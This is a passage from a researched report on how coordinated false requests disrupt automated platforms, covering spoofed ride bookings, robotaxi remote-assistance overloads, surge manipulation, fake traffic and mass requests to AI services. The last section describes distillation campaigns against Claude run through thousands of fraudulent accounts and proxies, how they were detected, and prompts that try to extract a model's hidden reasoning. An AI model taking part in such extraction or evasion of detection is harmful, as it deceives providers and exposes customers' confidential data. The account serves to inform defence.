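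The result depends on how much the simulated attacker knows. Lei and Ukkusuri gave the attacker the live position of every vacant car and a good approximation of the platform's matching rule, and let it cancel rides at no cost. Real attackers would rarely have all these advantages. The main lesson they draw is that a platform takes a significant risk when it shares the real-time locations of its vacant vehicles.

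The largest reported losses are from two studies of mobility-as-a-service, where a single platform plans and sells journeys across several kinds of transport. *Passenger spoofing attack for artificial Intelligence-based Mobility-as-a-Service* (Chu and Guo, 2023) simulated false passengers using New York data and found that they could remove about 70% of the platform's profit. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning-based passenger spoofing attack on Mobility-as-a-Service* (Chu and Guo, 2024) added synthetic data and several cooperating attackers, and reported losses of 70% of profit and 50% of passenger satisfaction.

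These percentages do not apply to a robotaxi fleet. The simulated platform has an AI coordinator that tailors its service to each passenger's profile and behaviour, and the false passengers exploit it by pretending to deserve priority. They would gain less from this lie on an ordinary ride app that treats customers alike. Verifying what passengers say about themselves would also stop much of this attack, but it would not stop a false booking from an account that appears legitimate. Passenger satisfaction is also calculated by the model rather than measured by a survey. The two studies are better evidence that a few false statements to an automated planner can cause a large loss than of how large the loss would be in practice.

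### Remote assistance

The cars in a driverless fleet share remote operators as well as dispatch. In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators to handle requests from about 3,000 vehicles across the United States, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is one operator for every 43 cars. This works because most cars need no help most of the time, and their requests are normally unrelated. If 3,000 cars together average 25 independent requests a minute, the total will rarely go above 40 in any one minute, and a company can staff for that.

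The calculation fails when many cars have the same problem at once. Suppose ten people answer questions and each answer takes two minutes, so the team can handle five questions a minute. On a normal day, three arrive each minute and no car waits long. If eight arrive each minute for 20 minutes, the backlog grows by three a minute and reaches 60, at which point a car that asks for help waits 12 minutes. When arrivals return to normal, the backlog shrinks by only two a minute, so clearing it takes another 30 minutes and the delays last 50 minutes in total.

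The delay also leaves dispatch with fewer free cars. A 12-minute stop turns a 15-minute ride into a 27-minute ride. If that happened on every trip, the 100 busy cars from the first example would complete fewer than 190 rides an hour instead of 300, even with no false bookings. A stopped car may also block the lane, so that the cars behind it get stuck and request remote assistance too.

A booking does not normally reach remote assistance staff. An attack could affect them only indirectly, if the cars it sent to one place got in each other's way. The public evidence for overload comes from accidental overloads, which can show that a shared resource has a limit and what happens on the street when a fleet exceeds it, but not that somebody could reach that limit by ordering rides. Of the two best-known cases, both in San Francisco, one began with a power cut across a third of the city and the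 other with a crowd of more than 100,000 people, neither of which bookings could produce.

### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains, a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

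Waymo's account supports the queueing explanation and is credible partly because it is unflattering, but it does not give the number of requests or the length of the waits. A rough calculation suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their total. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over six hours, and each had led to a request, staff would have received about 19 a minute. Seventy people could keep up with that if each answer took less than about three and a half minutes. The six hours are a guess, and Waymo's figure counts only successful crossings. Still, a backlog is easier to explain if many cars reached dark junctions at about the same time.

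Estimates of the number of stranded cars vary widely. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes and that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported hundreds of stranded cars. The higher figure is half of Waymo's national fleet the following March, so it may count some cars more than once. At a hearing that month, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, pointed to fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

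Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. The pause stopped all remaining Waymo rides in the city, including those that would have gone smoothly.

Waymo's lasting remedy was to have its cars ask remote staff fewer questions. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout it began sending cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and it promised better emergency procedures. Fewer questions shorten the queue, as extra staff would, and the benefit grows with the fleet, but cars then make more of these decisions without a person checking. KQED reported that Waymo's representatives at the hearing did not think the number or location of its remote operators would be a problem in a future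 emergency, and that Mahmood was incredulous.

### The gridlock of July 2026

The next large failure came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to see fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some stood idle so long that they had to be towed. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reported that more than 30 cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

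People disagree about whether the cars caused the jam or were caught in it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures. It confirmed that some batteries had run out in the traffic but did not say how many. Mayor Daniel Lurie's first statement mentioned the size of the crowd but not Waymo. Later that month, he wrote to California's transportation secretary that autonomous vehicles had become "immobilized in travel lanes" and had ultimately brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

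Uber also blamed Waymo. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes an email in which Uber told the city that a few obstructions can disrupt a whole network when an area has few ways in or out. By Uber's count, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at ten miles an hour or less at 9 pm, twice the share during a busy air show the previous October. That figure doesn't show what caused the traffic, and Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wanted state regulators to consider keeping Waymo off the streets during major events, but he called its stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things". Mahmood's inquiry also covered inadequate public transport.

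The accounts can be reconciled. Lurie wrote in his letter that the cars had trouble with "growing volumes" of traffic and pedestrians before they stopped moving. By that account, the crowd came first, and the stalled cars then made the jam worse by blocking lanes that other vehicles needed. KQED quotes the letter as saying that the gridlock also trapped the city's shuttles. It is still unknown how much worse the cars made the jam.

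The role of remote assistance is even less certain. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a company with a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at the same time. But many people in the area had also lost mobile phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car with no connection cannot get help. More staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car that cannot reach them.

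In that case somebody on the spot has to move the car. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie's letter cited reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed" that night and asked for a system that works as designed.

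## False signals that move prices and routes

A ride platform also uses the requests it receives to estimate demand. If many people in one district ask for cars, the platform raises fares there and sends idle cars towards it. Navigation services similarly estimate traffic from the speed of the phones on a road. These estimates are usually right, because most people who request a ride want one and most phones moving slowly along a main road are in traffic. But a group that agrees to behave differently can change the price or the route for everyone else without any single request, location report or log-off breaking a rule.

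Higher fares help end a real shortage by persuading some riders to wait and some drivers to come. If the shortage is false, they create a real imbalance by drawing cars away from places that needed them, and riders pay more for no reason.

### Drivers who logged off together

The clearest case of false signals moving prices comes from Reagan National Airport, outside Washington. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report from 2019, described a car park where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The software registered a shortage and added a surge fee, and the drivers switched their apps back on to collect it. One driver said the surge added $10 or $12, and sometimes $19, according to Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate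 to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*.

The drivers said Uber kept 35% to 40% of the fare and they could not cover their expenses. Lyft treated the matter as possible fraud and warned that it could remove drivers from the platform. Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, replied that drivers were finding ways to work together within the companies' terms.

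Four physicists in Dresden asked when this tactic pays. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, modelled two drivers who share an average of D customers, where D lies between one and two. If S drivers are online and S is less than D, the platform adds

surge fee = maximum surge × (D − S) / D

A driver who has logged off can return and accept a customer at the higher fare before the price adjusts. A driver who stayed online gets the first customer, though, and the other has only a chance of a second. With a base fare of $10, chosen here for illustration, their formulas give these average earnings per driver:

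| Customers (D) | Maximum surge | Both stay online | One logs off: online driver / offline driver | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $5 | $6.00 | $10.83 / $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.2 | $10 | $6.00 | $11.67 / $2.33 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $5 | $9.00 | $12.22 / $9.78 | $13.50 |
| 1.8 | $10 | $9.00 | $14.44 / $11.56 | $18.00 |

With 1.2 customers and a $5 maximum, the two drivers would both gain by logging off together, but each does better by staying online while the other logs off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both stay online. If the maximum rises to $10, logging off becomes worthwhile for a driver who trusts the other to do the same. With 1.8 customers, logging off earns a driver more whatever the other does.

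The table assumes that riders accept any fare. If higher fares put them off, a driver who logs off is more likely to end up without a rider, and the tactic is profitable in fewer situations. So it works best where there are many riders with few alternatives, such as at an airport late in the evening.

Capping surge fees is a weak remedy. In the table, halving the maximum fee removes the temptation when there are 1.2 customers but not when there are 1.8. Schröder and colleagues warn that a cap can backfire where riders are very sensitive to price, presumably because a small surge deters fewer of them. They suggest shared rides and better public transport instead.

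They then looked for signs of the practice elsewhere, using about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas, recorded from May 31 to June 30, 2019. The base fare changes slowly with traffic, while surge fees jump. At Reagan National, the surge fee jumped repeatedly in the evenings while traffic was steady, and the jumps had no apparent correlation with the number of seats on arriving planes, which they used as a measure of demand. Prices in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai showed a similar pattern of large, frequent jumps. San Francisco had few but strong surges, and Brussels had no significant surge activity.

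This is a good way to choose places to investigate, but weak evidence that drivers there were colluding. The pattern comes from one airport where drivers had admitted colluding, and other things could make a price jump repeatedly, such as passengers arriving in batches or a pricing rule that overreacts. Only the platform can see who logged off and when. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show all the surges were artificial.

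The Reagan National data suggest that the practice continued despite publicity and a cap. The recordings began about two weeks after the television report, and the evening peaks all reached the same height, which Schröder and colleagues attribute to a limit Uber had imposed in response.

### Traffic that is not there

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones through the streets of Berlin. Google Maps showed a traffic jam on one of the main bridges over the Spree, Hyperallergic reported in *Berlin Artist Walks the Streets With 99 Smartphones*. In *Google Maps Hacks*, the statement that accompanied the work, Ahlert (2020) writes that turning a green street red affects the physical world because the map sends cars another way. Nobody has published a count of drivers who took a detour. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Carter on IamExpat,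 said the company loved creative uses of its maps.

The 99 phones were on the street and moving at walking pace, so their location and speed data were accurate. The mistake was inferring from the slow phones that the street was full of slow cars.

Software can do the same without the phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) studied programs that pose as phones on Waze, a Google-owned navigation app whose users report traffic and accidents. They found that when no other users were nearby, a single fake device could create a jam on the map and cause the app to reroute their own test user. Large groups of fake devices could override the data from genuine drivers.

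The proposed defence relies on physical proximity. When two phones pass close to each other, the app occasionally has them confirm it over a short-range radio link, and the service records a connection between them. Over months, ordinary drivers build up a dense network of these connections. The false devices are only software and cannot pass near other phones, so they connect to the rest of the network only through the few real phones their owner carries. The service starts from trusted points, such as known public Wi-Fi stations, and follows a short series of random connections outward. These paths seldom reach the false devices, which therefore receive low trust scores.

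In a simulation with 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 false ones, the method ranked a random false device below a random genuine one more than 98% of the time if the attacker had a single real phone. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance. These results depend on a synthetic model of how often drivers meet, because no suitable public data existed. The defence also assumes that false devices exist only as software. Weckert's 99 phones were real and could have passed a test of physical presence, as could the drivers in the airport car park.

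Wang and colleagues told Google what they had found. In April 2016 Waze released a version that reported a user's location only while the user was driving, and hid where trips began and ended. The researchers estimated that this cut the location data from a typical user almost tenfold. The change mainly addressed another problem they had found, that false devices could follow real users, though Waze described it in its documentation as a way to save energy. The researchers still considered false devices an unsolved problem.

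A navigation service can also be wrong about future traffic. If many people ask for directions between the same two places, it spreads them over several routes to avoid a jam. Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024), in *PRADA*, considered an attacker who requests directions for journeys that nobody will make. The service then steers real drivers away from the roads it expects to be busy and onto a road the attacker has chosen, perhaps one that passes a particular restaurant. In a small simulated network with 40 genuine users, fewer than 35 false requests raised the number of genuine users on the chosen road from 12 to 20. The simulated attacker knew how the service made its recommendations, and requests placed without that knowledge had less effect on most roads.

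The defence limits how far new advice may depart from old advice for the same journey. If p° gives the probabilities with which the service used to recommend each route to a user, and p gives the new ones, then

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / pᵢ°) ≤ T

The left side is zero when the advice has not changed and grows as it shifts. T is the user's trust score. A low T protects against false demand but also keeps the user on the usual route when traffic has really changed. In the simulation, the limit reduced the effect of the attack on the chosen road and across the network. Simply giving each user the updated advice only half the time cut the effect by about half.

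Yang and colleagues also found that a false signal can improve traffic, an effect they call the resilience paradox. When all drivers take the route that is fastest for them, they may crowd onto a shortcut and slow everybody down. False demand that diverts some of them can then reduce total travel time.

### Refusing low-paid orders

In October 2019 two drivers for the American food-delivery company DoorDash, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when one driver turned down an order, the platform offered it to another for slightly more. They urged members to refuse any order paying less than $7, although the company's minimum was $3. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021). DoorDash said drivers were always free to reject orders, but coordinated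 refusals slowed deliveries.

Members of #DeclineNow say the campaign raised their pay, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure its effect. The best-known figures come from an informal comparison described in VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*. Drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who chose among orders earned $21.15. Each group worked little more than nine hours. Even if the difference is real, it shows only that a choosy driver can earn more while others take the bad orders, not that joint refusal made DoorDash pay more.

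The campaign is open to free-riding because the raise goes to the next driver who sees the order, who may not be a member. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the study of this problem to the economist Mancur Olson. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled the campaign and found that members gain by taking part when drivers are scarce. When there are too many drivers, somebody else accepts the low-paying order, and past a certain point members' earnings fall faster than those of non-members. Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts so that fewer compete for orders at once.

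#DeclineNow tried to hold its members together by suspending people who questioned the $7 rule. One former moderator told Bloomberg News that she had suspended hundreds, and that she later left because of the toxic atmosphere. The group could do nothing about new recruits, whom the company attracted with bonuses and who had never heard of the rule.

The drivers believed DoorDash's pricing followed a fixed rule. A platform that learns from its users' data may be easier to influence. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) gave the first formal account of groups that alter their own data according to a shared plan so that a model trained on it behaves as they want. They concluded that an extremely small fraction of users can have significant control over the result. Later work is more cautious about how well this works in practice. *Sync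 or Sink* (2025) describes a trade-off between a group's size and how precisely its members follow the plan, and experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* examine how groups with different aims can interfere with each other.

### Manipulation or bargaining

The airport drivers and the #DeclineNow members each coordinated among themselves to make software raise their pay. Lyft discussed the airport drivers in terms of fraud, while *Common Ground* (2026), a workshop at the FAccT conference on fairness in computing, lists #DeclineNow among collective strategies for changing how algorithms behave.

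A useful test for manipulation is whether the tactic would still work if the platform knew what was going on. This works better than asking whether each act conveys false information, because a driver who has logged off really is offline, just as Weckert's phones really were slow. DoorDash knew about #DeclineNow, whose demand was public, so whatever force the refusals had came from drivers' unwillingness to carry those orders at that price. The airport surge depended on the software treating waiting drivers as absent. If Uber had priced rides according to the number of drivers in the car park, the drivers would have had to hold out for a higher fare and lose rides in the meantime, as strikers do. By this test the log-offs were manipulation, even if the grievance behind them was fair.

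Harm to third parties is a poor way to tell the two apart. Airport passengers paid more, but strikes also hurt customers, and the resilience paradox shows that deception can leave drivers better off on average. Harm does affect how serious a case is, and it depends partly on the platform's own rules. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, some of whom let an AI agent decide where to go. The agents had read the platform's rules in plain language, which a European Union directive now requires platforms to give their workers. When the platform moved idle drivers to wherever it had just lost requests, drivers with agents took fares from the others. When it used a forecast instead, they served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride.

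Self-interest does not by itself make a tactic unfair, since companies also set prices in their own interest. It does matter whether the people using the tactic are parties to the deal. Delivery workers have a claim to negotiate their own pay, while a company that books false rides with a competitor is not negotiating anything. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* presents coordinated changes to data as a complement to regulation and to better design by firms. That role may justify some of these changes where users have no other influence, but a group is still relying on deception if its plan fails once the firm recognises the altered data.

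### Fleets without drivers

Neither the airport tactic nor #DeclineNow carries over to a robotaxi company that owns its cars, because there are no drivers to log off or decline badly paid trips. The company also knows how many cars are available. It could keep cars off the road to raise fares, but it sets the fares itself and has no need to feed its own software a false signal.

A company that learns from bookings can mistake a coordinated group's requests for real demand, and send cars to the area or raise fares there. Human drivers provide some protection because, unlike driverless cars, they can ignore the platform's advice. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation, agents that had not seen the rules declined about 80% of the offers to move elsewhere. Declining is wasteful when the platform is right about demand, but it helps when the demand is false.

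How long the error lasts probably depends on how the company plans where to send cars. If it responds only to requests it has just lost, a burst of false requests moves cars at once, but the effect should fade soon after the burst ends. A forecast built on weeks of bookings would change less at first but might repeat the error on later days. Wang and Fielbaum did not simulate false requests, so this is an inference from how the two methods use data.

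The limit on sudden changes proposed in *PRADA* could also apply to the movement of empty cars, with the same drawback of slowing the response to a real crowd after a concert. The company could instead give completed rides more weight than bookings, since a prankster who never gets in leaves no completed ride. It would then learn less about places where people want cars and cannot get them, because unmet demand produces no completed rides either.

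False traffic threatens a driverless fleet only to the extent that the fleet relies on outside maps. The fleet's own cars measure traffic speed on the roads they use, so they can correct a false jam on a street where some of them are driving, but not on a street that all of them are avoiding because of the map.

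## Mass requests to AI services and from AI agents

Someone who sends a request to an AI service gets an answer they can keep and reuse, whereas a false ride booking leaves the sender with only a cancellation fee. People may therefore have reason to send a model millions of valid requests even if they do not want to disrupt it. AI systems also send requests to websites, shops and booking services, and can overload them without anyone intending it.

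### What a request uses up

Programs reach an AI model through an application programming interface (API), a published set of rules for sending requests and receiving replies. The customer's program sends a prompt, along with a key that identifies the account to bill, and the provider runs the model and returns its answer. Providers measure the work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually charge separately for those the model reads and those it writes:

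price of a request = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

Suppose an AI service charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. An ordinary question that takes 2,000 tokens to ask and 1,000 to answer costs 3.5 cents. An equally ordinary request, in which a coding agent sends 200,000 tokens of code and gets 10,000 back, costs $1.25, about 36 times as much.

A request also takes up time on the provider's chips, which are limited in number. The person who types the prompt often does not pay for it. For example, a shop with a chatbot on its website pays for every question a visitor asks.

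An AI service's answer can be worth far more than its price because a developer can train another model on it. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers of a strong "teacher" model. A former engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples.

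### The campaigns reported in February 2026

The best-documented distillation campaigns targeted Claude, the family of models made by the American company Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of having more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their replies) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, which targeted programming and the use of software tools. It attributed more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and targeted a wider range of skills, including data analysis and computer vision. It attributed more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, which used some of them to have Claude grade answers.

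Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies got around this through commercial proxy services, which resell access using large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The accounts were detectable mainly because they resembled each other. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Moonshot used several types of account, which made them harder to link, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and found that its timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it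 within 24 hours. Many honest developers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch is suspicious only in accounts that other evidence already links.

Anthropic also published an approximate example of the prompts, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "grounded in real data and supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A bank or a marketing firm could write the same instruction, and because software reuses prompts, it would be normal for one customer to send it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic found it unusual that variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of supposedly separate accounts, all concentrating on the same narrow skill.

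The requests passed Anthropic's checks at the time, but the accounts were fraudulent and broke the company's terms and regional restrictions. As with the Chicago restaurant bookings, perfect identity checks would have stopped most of the requests.

### Larger numbers in September

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns and accused four more Chinese companies. One of them, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude. Anthropic gave no new count for SenseTime or MiniMax.

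| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
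| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count | |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign had nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A busy coding agent might have that many, but a person typing questions would not.

Moonshot's accounts were much less conspicuous. Anthropic found that the company had secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day for each, though the accounts may also have carried other traffic. Real customers had written the prompts for their own reasons, so the content would have looked genuine,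 and only Moonshot intended to use the requests together to gather training data.

Those customers also bore some of the harm. Anthropic said the relayed requests included internal code and working login credentials from several large Chinese companies, whose engineers could not have known that the material was going to an American competitor of Moonshot.

Other prompts in the campaigns tried to make Claude reveal the reasoning it writes before answering, which Anthropic hides or summarises. A filter can often recognise such an attempt from one prompt, so these prompts are closer to single-request attacks.

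The counts depend on how much traffic Anthropic has traced. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September figure, for a period one month later, is five times as large. Even at the peak rate, the additional 122 million exchanges would have taken about 40 days. Either the campaign grew sharply after the June count, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

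The US government made similar accusations on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, its signals-intelligence agency, published an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

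The agencies also suggested that AI companies could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would then get worse answers and have no way to find out. Honest customers who are refused an answer know it and can complain.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences had cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. According to 许's Chinese article on the announcement, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the filter that blocks attempts to extract reasoning wrongly stops fewer than one in a thousand requests, and Anthropic had closed some accounts within two hours of an attack. It had also turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. At an assumed average of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million.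 Providers have an obvious reason to stop denial-of-service attacks, but they earn money from distillers who pay and are harmed only once a competing model appears.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese officials reject the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The foreign ministry also dismissed the advisory, but *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry did not answer the allegations against each company.

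The ministry is right that distillation is common. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic itself notes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore distinguishes authorised from "adversarial" distillation. Both can use the same computing steps, but they differ in permission and in how the developer obtained the answers. Some Americans also support the charge of a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Willison (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, proposed a law to stop AI companies from forbidding distillation, at least by American firms, because it is "literally just querying the API"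 and nearly impossible to prevent.

These arguments are about whether anyone should be free to train on a model's answers. They are a weaker defense of using false identities or stolen payment cards, or of passing customers' confidential documents to another company without telling the customers.

How much the student models learned is harder to establish. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, examined the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax had far more traffic. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, while one of Olmo 3's training datasets had 20 billion. Even so, Lambert did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies'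 progress. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a student worse, and today's best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.

The September count undermines part of this assessment, because DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times the total Lambert dismissed. The count does not affect the point about reinforcement learning.

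Anthropic's experiments suggest that the full written reasoning is especially valuable for training. According to 许's article, a model trained on Claude's complete reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. This difference doesn't measure how much a company gains by distilling instead of using other data.

Outside estimates differ just as much. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data, AsiaOne reports. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. Michael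 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The most direct evidence that distillation mattered to a developer is a delay at Z.AI after distillation became harder. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The explanation rests on that single anonymous source, and new American limits on computing power threatened to delay the model further.

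All the counts of exchanges with Claude come from Anthropic, because only the provider can see this traffic. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. The advisory has the backing of three agencies, though they may have relied partly on information from the AI companies. Reuters provides more independent support. It reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, in which researchers openly describe training on answers from American models. These documents confirm that the practice is widespread, but not the number of fraudulent accounts.

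Google also reported that it had disrupted extraction attempts against Gemini involving more than 100,000 prompts. It said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News that such attacks do not typically put average users at risk, because they do not threaten the confidentiality or availability of the service. Moonshot's relayed requests are an exception, since they did threaten confidentiality. Google's view on availability fits distillation, because a distiller needs the service to keep working in order to collect answers.

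### Running up the bill

Other senders may want to make the service fail or bankrupt its owner. OWASP, which also catalogues denial of inventory, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The risk arises when an application lets users run excessive, uncontrolled amounts of work on a model. This can make the service slow or unavailable, leave the owner with a ruinous bill (sometimes called "denial of wallet"), or let someone copy the model, so the category includes distillation.

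If 1,000 accounts each ask a shop's chatbot 100 questions a day at 3.5 cents a question, the shop pays $3,500 a day, although each account costs it only $3.50. The shop can set a spending limit, but once the false questions use it up, the chatbot stops answering real customers too. The text-message fraud studied by Chiapponi and colleagues created the same choice between paying for false requests and losing the service.

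The best-known outage that an AI company has blamed on hostile traffic came in November 2023. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed repeatedly two days after the company announced new products at its first developer conference. Chief executive Sam Altman had warned of instability because demand was exceeding expectations. On its status page, OpenAI then blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", and a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. OpenAI may therefore have faced a flash crowd and an attack in the same week. It did not publish what the hostile traffic contained, so the incident does not show that valid prompts can bring down a large AI service.

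Thieves can also use a stolen API key to run up its owner's bill. In one of the break-ins Anthropic described in September, intruders used a stolen key for about three weeks.

### Crawlers

AI companies also send requests in bulk. They use crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, to gather training data and look up information for chatbots. Most of these visits are valid requests for public pages.

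The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to programs that collect pictures for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. Wikimedia stores copies of popular pages in data centres close to its readers, so it needs relatively few resources to serve a million people who look up the same news event. Crawlers also open pages that nobody has read for months, which the central servers have to supply.

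This extra load from crawlers leaves less capacity for a flash crowd. When the former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could handle. But many people also watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which filled some of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour and slowed page loading for some readers. Readers caused the surge, but crawlers had already taken some of the spare capacity, much as false bookings use up a fleet's idle cars.

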